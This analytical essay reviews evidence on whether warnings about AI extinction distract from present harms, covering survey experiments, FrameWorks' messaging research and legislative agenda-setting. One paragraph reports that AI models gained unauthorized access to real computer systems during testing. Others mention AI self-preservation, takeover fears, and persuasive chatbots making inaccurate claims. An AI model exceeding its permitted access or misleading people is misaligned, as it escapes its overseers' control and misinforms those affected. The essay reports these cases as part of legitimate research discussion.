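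The argument is strongest as a claim about incentives. Nobody can sue a company over a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so a company might well prefer a debate about future machines to one about the products it sells now. Bender still held this view in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

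### Worry, attention and money

The hypothesis combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is about individual worry. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that predictions of doom make misinformation and privacy hazards look "trifling" by comparison. The second is about the attention of journalists and politicians, who have limited room on front pages and summit agendas. The third is about money and expertise, since a grant or a researcher's career devoted to one problem is unavailable for another.

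Research on climate change shows that attention to a problem can fall while worry about it barely changes. Psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about one threat falls when another becomes prominent. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, tested this by surveying the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before, and on the fourth the drop was tiny. Over roughly the same period, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. Whether a study finds distraction can therefore depend on whether it measures worry or attention.

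Other evidence on the finite pool of worry is mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites studies in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a rival theory, that worry about one threat spills over to others. If that is right, someone frightened by a story about extinction might also worry more about biased software.

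### What the argument assumes

Critics usually make the distraction argument in opinion pieces and interviews, where it is hard to see exactly what they are assuming. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, it leads AI companies to frame public debate around future risks, and it leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
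2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. The first is entirely empirical, since each of its four parts claims both that something is happening and that talk of extinction is causing it. The second is also mostly empirical, though it looks like a point of logic, because it depends on whether attention to one risk takes attention away from another.

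Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the claim that stories about extinction draw concern away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than talk of extinction. AI executives have a lot of influence over policy, but so did tobacco and energy executives, who played down the dangers of their products. Google took an image generator offline in February 2024 because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate, which it would have had little reason to do if it could have turned everyone's attention to the distant future. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

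These are good examples, but only examples, and Swoboda and colleagues sometimes treat a lack of evidence for a cause as evidence against it. Even if ChatGPT explains most of the investment, other causes could explain the rest. Sam Altman's remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings helped lead to the founding of OpenAI is at least a hint that fear can attract builders. The reconstruction also makes the critics' argument harder to prove than necessary, since any one of the four effects could be enough to cause a distraction. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, has a stake in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

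They concede that some distraction is possible. A developer worried about present harms might pay to remove biased and toxic material from training data, and someone worried about extinction might consider that money wasted.

The reconstruction leaves out a value judgment, which is that a distraction matters less than whatever it displaces. Price, a philosopher, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. For a danger to the whole species, he suggests a crude ceiling of about one in 10 million, the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight. If the danger is anywhere near as large as many AI researchers think, it would make sense to move some attention towards it, even if other causes suffered. Price's principle doesn't determine how much attention to move, though, and a regulator who used it to set budgets could end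 up spending everything on the worst disaster anyone can imagine. Price would rather have one community work on both kinds of risk.

Researchers can measure displacement, a fall in concern, attention or money for present harms when talk of extinction increases. But two people who agree on all the data can still disagree about whether this talk is a distraction, because they disagree about how serious the danger of extinction is.

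### Five headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about existential risks from AI makes people worry less about its present harms. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people recruited online: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines about existential risks, each with a short opening text. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would be similar across groups.

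In the first study, participants rated how capable AI is of causing various problems. Hoes and Gilardi then realized that this question mixed up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be. In the second study, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
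|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
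| Impact of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted p-values correct for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If none were true, about three would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but not less capable of causing immediate harm. In Study 1, they made people think it more capable of both, which fits the theory that worry about one kind of risk spills over to the other. In Study 3, people in every group rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones.

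The awkward result is a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2. People who had read about the end of humanity thought bias or misinformation would matter less, though they didn't think it was less likely. This is what we would expect if the complaint about "trifling" harms were right. The drop was clearly significant before the adjustment and missed the threshold by a thousandth after it, which is no reason to ignore it.

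Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce the drop. Its p-value suggests that the true effect probably lies between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as Study 2's is unlikely for the people Study 3 covered. But Study 3's participants were all American, while half of Study 2's were British, and no later study checked whether the British participants accounted for the drop. The questionnaires may also have narrowed the gap between the groups. In Study 3, everyone rated every statement, including those about existential risk, so even the control group was thinking about catastrophe.

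I would therefore read the title of the paper, which says that these narratives "do not distract", as slightly too strong.

 

A safer conclusion is that a few headlines about extinction have no consistent effect on worry about present harms, and that any reduction is probably small. Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, which is strange if they were picturing the end of humanity.

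Speculative stories can widen people's sense of what might go wrong. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), people who read a story about a medical AI system named a broader range of harms than a control group did, and people who also discussed the story named the broadest. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types and measured how evenly they were spread. The control group's answers were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over five types, compared with nearly eight for readers and 13 for those who also discussed the story. However, none of these stories was about extinction, and stories set in a clinic naturally lead people to think about patients.

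### An hour of argument

Five headlines take a minute or two to read. Two other studies gave people more to think about, though both have serious limits as tests of distraction.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Each read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by the technologist Bill Joy and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was an ordinary *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

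Their opinions barely moved, and no text had a statistically significant effect. Familiarity with the arguments probably doesn't explain this for many of them, since about 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The study was too small to detect subtle effects, as only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Around 90% of those Field emailed never replied.

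People who knew more of the safety vocabulary were more worried about catastrophe. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but the worry could easily come first, since worried people have more reason to read about the subject.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found a larger shift in views among an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Among the 89 people who answered surveys before and after the event, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar rose from 50% to 70%.

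That figure overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only jump from one range to the next. The average rose by about six points, and 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. Newcomers changed their answers the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

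People who attend a talk about a book with that title are not typical. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question, the median answer was 5%. The Harvard study also had no comparison group, its second survey came straight after the talk, and the speaker helped write the paper. Neither Kestin and Soares nor Field asked about present harms, which is the largest problem for the distraction hypothesis. Nearly everyone surveyed at Harvard agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority "alongside" other large risks, but people could agree with that wording without lowering the priority of any other risk.

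Ratings have the same weakness. A participant can give ten out of ten to deepfakes, job losses and extinction, but a committee with one free afternoon has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in its review of the dispute. It argues that the headline experiments count against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals, but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

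### Searches, summits and laws

The evidence on attention is weaker, because researchers can't randomly assign news coverage to whole countries. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a late 2023 analysis of how attention to present harms changed after extinction became a popular subject that spring. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety camp than to its critics.

Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and copyright were all higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months before. That is the opposite of what we would expect if warnings about extinction drew concern away from present harms, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same weeks as the most prominent warnings, and interest in AI was growing generally. In a statistical model meant to account for this growth, weeks with unusually many searches about existential risk also had unusually many searches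 for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software.

Searches for copyright were lower, and searches for "AI ethics" were very slightly lower. All these associations are modest, and the author admits that the model omits other factors that could explain them. Still, they make it hard to believe that talk of extinction eliminated public interest in present harms.

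Politicians' behaviour in 2023 gives evidence for both answers. Biden's October executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. A few days later the British government held its AI Safety Summit, where three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said that existing international and national processes were better places to deal with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable. They compare it to a climate summit that concentrates on global warming and leaves habitat loss to others, but the comparison holds only if those existing processes are actually dealing with present harms.

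Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that the British AI summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, a set of talks among rich democracies, left a "visibility gap" between harms that researchers have documented and the speculative risks that governments discuss. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage.

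The review is good evidence that researchers had described many harms by 2023, but it covered only academic papers, so it isn't evidence about which harms governments left out. To show that, someone would have to go through the agendas and communiqués as well. To show a distraction, they would have to find that present harms received more space before the warnings started. The roundtables in Britain are consistent with the complaint, but they are one event.

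According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, international AI conferences still focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, but policymakers turned away from existential risk at the Paris summit of February 2025. Brookings approves of the shift, arguing that resources are limited and other risks are more urgent, which is a milder form of the distraction argument. The shift could be a useful test of that argument. If it is right, present harms should get more attention now that extinction has dropped off the agenda, but governments could just as easily spend the time discussing investment.

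By September 2026, public debate had returned to extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that reached lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people after a researcher resigned from Anthropic. The search data come from 2023 and the headline experiments from 2024, when the subject was much less prominent, so a larger wave of alarm could have effects that neither would have detected.

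### Grants and careers

The same 2023 analysis covered grants from two American foundations that support work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the warnings had become front-page news, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for Hanna's institute also rose, from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but did not say over how many years.

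These grants are evidence that talk of extinction did not cause donors to abandon these groups. But foundations take months to decide, so some of the money may reflect their priorities in 2022, and the groups might have received more without the competition. The groups are also among the best known in the field, and a list of successful grants wouldn't include a small group that lost its funding.

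The HeraldNet opinion column *We should worry more about AI’s creators than AI itself* describes "a crisis of funding and attention" in AI ethics and blames technology companies, which hire people to raise ethical concerns and then don't want to hear the inconvenient ones. If that is right, the field could be short of money and jobs for reasons that have little to do with stories about extinction.

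Expertise may matter most of these, because a foundation can increase a grant within a year but an experienced auditor takes longer to train. It is also the hardest to study. A study would have to follow researchers' careers to find out how many people who used to test hiring software for bias now test powerful models for dangerous abilities, why they moved, and whether anyone took over their old work.

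## Designing an alternative story and testing it on the public

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises charities and campaigners on how to talk about social problems, wrote an alternative story about AI, tested it on the public, and published the results in May 2026. *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for campaigners that followed in August, names two stories that FrameWorks wants to displace, one in which AI is inevitable progress and one in which it is an autonomous force that threatens humanity. FrameWorks' alternative, a version of the immediate-harms narrative, is that people build AI, that it carries society's inequalities into decisions about policing or health care, and that the public can change this through regulation.

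### The beliefs FrameWorks wanted to change

In October 2020, FrameWorks began studying what the public thinks about AI by holding 25 two-hour interviews with Americans. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021) describes these interviews. By 2026, FrameWorks had identified four assumptions common among the public.

First, people equate AI with innovation. They see technology as a tool that makes life easier, so they assume it is basically good. In the 2020 interviews, they thought of Alexa and Fitbit more readily than of robots taking over. Second, they set AI against humans and worry that it will replace workers or make people lazy, which leads them to overlook the people who design and use it. Third, they treat AI as a consumer product. When interviewers asked about its effects on society, people talked about who could afford smart gadgets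 but hardly mentioned that a program might score some people unfairly. Last, they assume that the technology itself is objective, so harm must come from bad actors or glitches. One interviewee suggested implanting AI "chips" in children at risk of abuse so that social workers could watch them around the clock.

FrameWorks treats all four as obstacles, but not all of them are mistakes. The belief that bias is only a glitch conflicts with the evidence from the hospital algorithm, but the worry that AI will replace workers is a forecast that may prove right.

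FrameWorks also knew which views it wanted to promote before it asked the public anything. In August and September 2020, its researchers interviewed 11 experts and advocates chosen with the MacArthur Foundation, according to the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement, *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI* (2021). The ideas they took from these interviews included regulating or prohibiting some uses of AI. The MacArthur Foundation, which supported this phase, says the recommendations are meant in part to "increase support for needed policies". A sponsor with a policy goal can fund sound research, but it has less reason to ask whether the policies are needed.

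### Thirty-two messages

In December 2022 FrameWorks interviewed another 50 people and tested seven metaphors for AI, including an amplifier, a telescope and a rigged game. A pilot survey of 250 people then compared five definitions of AI. Respondents answered nine questions, read one definition and answered the questions again. Their understanding improved on average, though only 21% said their understanding had changed. Everyone read a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

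The two most effective definitions describe AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data. One adds that AI lacks human awareness or consciousness.

In August 2023, 36 people met in six online groups to discuss examples from health care, policing and child welfare, along with values such as justice and civil rights. Fifty interviews followed a year later. The main evidence comes from three survey experiments with 1,557, 2,931 and 3,379 people. Respondents either read one of 32 short messages for at least 30 seconds or went straight to the questions. If the experimental groups were equal in size, each had about 225 people.

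FrameWorks Institute charts results for only seven of the 32 messages:

| Message | Belief | Change from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data produce biased results (two versions) | AI is unbiased | −3.0% and −3.2% |
| The same two versions | Biased AI, or biased generative AI, causes harm | +2.8% to +7.2% |
| People do the work at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
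| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| The same message | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% |

These effects are small. FrameWorks scored beliefs from 0 to 100, but its charts show percentage changes without the control group's averages. If the control group averaged 60, a rise of 6.5% would be about four points. The changes also closely follow the wording of the messages. People who had just read that AI doesn't work without humans became less likely to say that AI works without them, which may show only that they had paid attention to the message.

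The "echo" metaphor made no clear difference until FrameWorks added a passage about power. A definition alone didn't make people see that AI can be biased. The results are unknown for most of the other messages, which included a comparison of AI to a machine that shreds data and tapes the pieces back together, two attacks on a "rigged" economy and several visions of a better future. Some of these may have failed or even backfired. FrameWorks recommends appealing to justice and says its surveys support this, but it doesn't chart the result beside those for fairness and rights, so campaigners can't tell whether justice worked better.

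### What the surveys can't support

The charts mark five of the 12 effects as significant at the usual 5% level and another four only at the 10% level. FrameWorks says it doesn't usually base recommendations on results that meet only the 10% level but does consider them when looking for broader patterns.

That rule is lenient for a study with so many comparisons. The study tested 32 messages against the control groups on questions covering five subjects, which makes at least 160 comparisons. If no message had any effect, about eight comparisons would still pass at the 5% level and 16 at the 10% level. FrameWorks describes no correction for this. Findings that recur across similar messages, such as the drop in the belief that AI is unbiased, are the most likely to hold up.

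The data are also old. FrameWorks dates the surveys from July 2022 to March 2023, which would mean that even the last respondents answered within four months of ChatGPT's release, and that most had little or no experience of chatbots. But it says elsewhere that testing began in December 2022 and that the August 2023 discussions helped it refine the survey messages, so some of these dates must be wrong. The later interviews covered only 50 people, and none of this work tested how the messages would fare during the alarm about extinction in September 2026.

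The surveys also asked about policies, such as letting citizens sue companies whose AI causes harm, and about whether a candidate's position on AI would affect respondents' votes, but the charts cover neither subject. Yet the August toolkit says that talking about power "increases support for regulation and oversight". The closest evidence FrameWorks gives comes from interviews, in which people who had read about power suggested remedies such as stricter rules for the industry. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement* (2026), a web page introducing the research, goes further, describing the strategies as "proven to successfully shift public discourse". But the survey respondents read alone and answered immediately, and FrameWorks reports no follow-up.

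### Informed or reassured?

Some participants in the interviews and group discussions said AI thinks for itself and could one day "take over". They seemed reassured after reading that AI has no consciousness. The FrameWorks Institute counts this as a success because the conversation moved away from "unrealized dystopian concerns" and towards what people can control.

A machine can be dangerous without being aware of anything. A computer virus, for example, can shut down a hospital. The best-known recent case for extinction risk, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't depend on awareness. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page on the book's website, explains that the book is about intelligence and doesn't discuss machine consciousness. Someone who stops fearing a takeover because AI isn't conscious has accepted a bad argument, however unlikely a takeover may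 be.

"Finding patterns" is also a poor guide to what AI systems do in 2026. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that some of Anthropic's most powerful models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic calls the models' actions misaligned, but says the models never strayed from trying to solve their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop. The incident was far from a takeover, but a person who knew only that AI finds patterns would not have expected it to break into computer systems.

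The definition of AI has narrowed as the systems have become more capable. In 2021, Conklin and colleagues described AI as computer systems that can perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, which would cover a model that attacks a network. The August 2026 toolkit improves on the pattern-finding definition by adding that AI uses patterns to make predictions or support decisions. The toolkit's definition still omits systems that act, and its wording was not among the five in the pilot. According to the toolkit, the contrast with human intelligence also "reassures people that humans remain responsible for how AI is used". People are responsible for AI, but they may not always be able to control it.

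FrameWorks says its definition leaves out some technical nuance because it is meant as a starting point for discussing AI's social effects, and communicators can add complexity later. This is a reasonable defence, since every one-sentence definition leaves something out, and this one suits the software the project started with, which scores patients, families and neighbourhoods. FrameWorks also warns that saying AI isn't conscious may make people think it is free of error, and advises campaigners to explain human involvement and biased data as well.

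The defence would be stronger if the definition left the question of takeover open. But FrameWorks recommends the definition partly because it corrects the belief that AI is a thinking being and a danger to humanity's survival. This treats a disputed question as settled, and anyone who adds complexity later will have to undo that conclusion. A campaigner who frightened people by saying that AI hates them would deserve the same criticism.

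The questionnaires can't show whether readers were better informed or just calmer. Agreement with statements such as "AI can think and reason just like humans can" counts as a misconception, but the questionnaires don't ask what AI can do. Researchers could instead describe several real and invented events and ask which ones AI systems have caused. Better-informed readers would answer more accurately, while readers who were just calmer would tend to dismiss the alarming events, including real ones.

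### A health-care example that runs backwards

FrameWorks' health-care example contains a plainer error. Its material for the 2023 discussions describes insurers using AI to decide which patients need extra care, and states that "Higher spending equals lower future risk." It adds that because Black families have historically spent less on care, the program often labels Black patients high-risk and disqualifies them from extra help. The 2026 brief recommends a similar example to campaigners, with the words "Lower spending equals higher risk".

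FrameWorks doesn't name its source, but its example closely resembles the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, except that both links are reversed. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that the program's scores predict future costs, so low spending leads to a low score, and that patients with high scores get extra care.

FrameWorks gets both steps of its explanation backwards, but the two mistakes cancel out, so it still reaches the correct conclusion that Black patients miss out on care.

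A hospital manager who knows the software could easily embarrass a campaigner who repeated this explanation. Anyone who believed it would also want the wrong remedy, which is for the program to label fewer Black patients high-risk, whereas correcting the real program gives more of them high scores. FrameWorks was looking for examples that would turn a conversation towards preventing harm, and a backwards explanation can do that as well as a correct one. The August toolkit still suggests health care as a subject but omits this explanation.

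### Does persuasion have to cost accuracy?

The best evidence on this question comes from a study of chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models that tried to change their minds, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to argue with facts and evidence. But under this instruction, only 62% of the claims made by one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

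Persuasiveness rose with the number of claims, and the inaccuracies appear to have been a by-product rather than what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. One kind of extra training even raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without measurably changing persuasiveness. These findings are about chatbots, not campaigners, but the health-care example fits the pattern, since getting the facts backwards doesn't make it more persuasive. A campaign could fix such errors by having someone who knows the software check each message before testing it.

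Checking facts won't help when the accurate message is less persuasive because it includes something inconvenient. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive official texts with balanced ones that set out benefits and risks, admitted uncertainty, described the quality of the evidence and corrected likely misunderstandings. In an experiment on Covid vaccines, readers trusted the two versions about equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. In another, 1,034 people read about a proposed nuclear power station. Readers rated the balanced text 4.92 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the persuasive one 4.70, but those who read the persuasive text supported the power station more. Everyone read one text or the other, so the persuasive text may have raised support, or the balanced one may have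 lowered it.

The gain in trust came mainly from people who had been neutral or sceptical. FrameWorks wrote its toolkit for "progressive movements", whose members may not need much convincing, but many of the people they hope to persuade do. A definition of AI that acknowledges what the systems can now do might win less agreement from these people at first but be easier to defend after the next incident.

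## Legislators: a field experiment and a study of five million tweets

FrameWorks tested its messages on the public, but legislators pass the laws, and they have time for only some of the issues brought to them. Political scientists call the process that determines which issues get attention "agenda-setting". A story about AI could reach legislators if somebody sends it to them or if they pick it up from public discussion. Researchers have studied both routes in the United States.

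### Six emails to 7,300 offices

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan think tank to email every US state legislator's office, about 7,300 in total, inviting the legislators to a webinar on AI that December. This was a field experiment, meaning it took place during the recipients' ordinary work rather than in a questionnaire.

The researchers sent each office one of six versions, chosen at random. Two contained a narrative, two contained expert information with a fact sheet, and two served as controls that only described the think tank and linked to its website. In each pair, one version emphasized economic and international competition and the other emphasized ethics. One narrative was about the rivalry between the US and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition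 software.

Offices counted as engaged if someone clicked on a link or signed up for the webinar. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) reports that, compared with the control, narratives increased engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, a difference too small to show that either works better. Ethical messages did as well as economic ones in both parties.

These percentages don't show how many offices responded. A 34% increase would mean 34 more responses per 1,000 offices if 100 had responded to the control email, but only three or four more if ten had. The control email, a think tank's description of itself, was also deliberately dull. A legislator who ignores it may open almost anything about AI, so comparing stories with expert information is more revealing than comparing either with the control. The comparison between stories and expert information is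 evidence against the common assumption that legislators facing a technical subject mainly want technical advice.

The experiment measured interest by tracking clicks, and didn't follow offices to see whether anyone changed their mind or drafted a law. A click takes a second, may come from an aide, and commits nobody to anything. A legislator who supports facial recognition might open the story about Williams to prepare an answer to it. Before voting on the subject, the same legislator would need a bill and would probably hear from the police, software companies and party leaders.

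Interest also varied by state. Some state legislatures are in session for about one month a year, while others employ large permanent staffs. Legislators in states with better-resourced legislatures engaged much more, as did those in states that had not yet passed any AI laws. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma, since the legislatures that most need information may be the least able to take it in.

Stories may catch legislators' attention on other subjects too. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomized trials of emails about substance use. The recipients had already shown an interest in the subject, whereas Schiff and Schiff wrote to legislators regardless of interest.

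### Does Congress follow the public?

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied the other route of influence. He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag "#AI" from 2017 to 2019, the 1,477 tweets about AI that members of Congress sent in the same period, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keyword lists to find three frames: innovation (AI's economic benefits), ethics, and competition with other countries.

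If the public and Congress both tweet more about AI in the same week, either could be following the other. Schiff therefore used vector autoregression, a method that tests whether one group's past activity helps to predict another's. For Congress, the model looks like this:

C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + p₁P(t−1) + p₂P(t−2) + n₁N(t−1) + n₂N(t−2) + error

Here C(t) is the number of congressional tweets in week t, and P and N are the numbers of public tweets and newspaper articles. The b terms account for Congress's own past tweeting, since one busy week often follows another. If p₁ and p₂ are zero, the public's tweets from the past two weeks don't improve the forecast. Otherwise, public attention precedes congressional attention in a way that Congress's own past tweeting can't explain. Two similar equations predict the public's tweets and the newspaper's articles. Schiff then simulated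 a sudden jump in one group's activity and traced the model's predictions for the others.

A jump in public tweets about AI predicted more tweets about AI from Congress, but not the reverse. Public attention explained about 9 or 10% of the variation in Congress's attention. When Schiff analyzed each frame separately, the public led Congress on innovation but not on ethics or competition.

A simpler model, which compares the two groups within the same week, gave a similar pattern:

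| Subject | Public tweets | Congressional tweets | Extra congressional tweets in a week when public tweets rise by one standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 4,895,518 | 1,477 | 1.49 (+22.4%) | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 925,642 | 417 | 0.46 (+20.2%) | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 242,804 | 413 | 0.26 (+13.1%) | 0.149 |
| Competition | 189,640 | 187 | 0.03 (+3.7%) | 0.733 |

The percentages look large because Congress tweeted so little about AI. Schiff uses a baseline of 6.66 tweets a week, but 1,477 tweets over three years average about 9.5 a week. With that higher baseline, the first increase would be about 16%.

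The study also didn't establish that public talk about the economy influenced Congress more than talk about ethics did. It found no clear evidence that talk about ethics led Congress, but the estimate for ethics is positive and differs from the estimate for innovation by only 0.2 tweets a week. Judging by the p-values, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

Reacting first also doesn't prove influence. If a company announces a new product and the public reacts within a day while congressional offices take a week, the public will appear to lead even if no member of Congress read any of the public's tweets. Schiff acknowledges that the models leave out such events and warns against treating the results as proof of causation.

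He suggests two reasons why politicians might not have responded to public concern about ethics. They may listen only to messages they already like, or the public may have cared more about innovation. But the study's sample of the public was people who used "#AI", who were probably younger, more educated and more often male than Americans in general. Only about 5% of their tweets used the ethics keywords. Someone whose brother had been wrongly arrested might well have tweeted about the police without using the hashtag.

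### How ethics reached Congress, and what happened to it there

Congress did become interested in ethics. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of its AI tweets that used the ethics keywords rose from almost nothing to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress must have picked up the subject from someone other than the public on Twitter. Plausible sources are academics and campaign groups who contact offices directly, since the email experiment shows that an ethical story from a think tank can get a legislator's attention.

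The simplest way to reconcile the two studies is that a legislator may open a story about a wrongful arrest when a respectable organization sends it, but not notice thousands of strangers worrying about the same thing. The studies also measured different things, clicks by state legislators in 2021 and tweets by members of Congress before the pandemic. And because the tweet study couldn't clearly separate ethics from innovation, the findings may not conflict.

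Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, examined 63 federal documents on AI published between 2016 and 2020 and found that they emphasized ethics in general statements but often didn't follow with specific proposals. Officials paid more attention to privacy, transparency and trust than to fairness, inequality and human rights, and they often valued trust because it would encourage consumers to adopt AI. Schiff suggests that officials preferred problems with technical solutions. An agency can require better data protection, but reducing inequality would mean challenging the economic goals the documents were written to serve.

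The studies of the documents, tweets and emails are all from one dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), so they share a researcher and much of their approach to frames. All three predate ChatGPT.

### Which stories divide the parties

The email experiment found no difference between Republicans and Democrats. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines how long such agreement can last and proposes four triggers that can turn a new issue into a party dispute: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to.

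The clearest case is a 2019 Idaho bill on software that scores defendants before trial, similar to the COMPAS program. The bill's supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased. Some legislators disputed this, and a representative of the state's defence lawyers called bias in algorithms "a theoretical potential problem" compared with the real unfairness of cash bail. The bill's Republican sponsor then emphasized secrecy instead, arguing that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each fact about a defendant. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept the public's right to inspect it, and passed the bill unanimously.

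The story about racial bias got the bill a hearing, but the law that resulted doesn't require the software to be fair. It may still help, because outsiders need to examine a program to find bias in it. The people telling this counter-narrative also had mixed motives, some of them commercial. A leading supporter, who helped draft the bill, headed the American Bail Coalition, whose members insure bail bonds and lose business when courts release people without bail.

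In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against making certain employers report the race of applicants and hires. Colorado's 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote after insurers testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. A year later, a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, it covered schools as well as the police, and its opponents were less organized.

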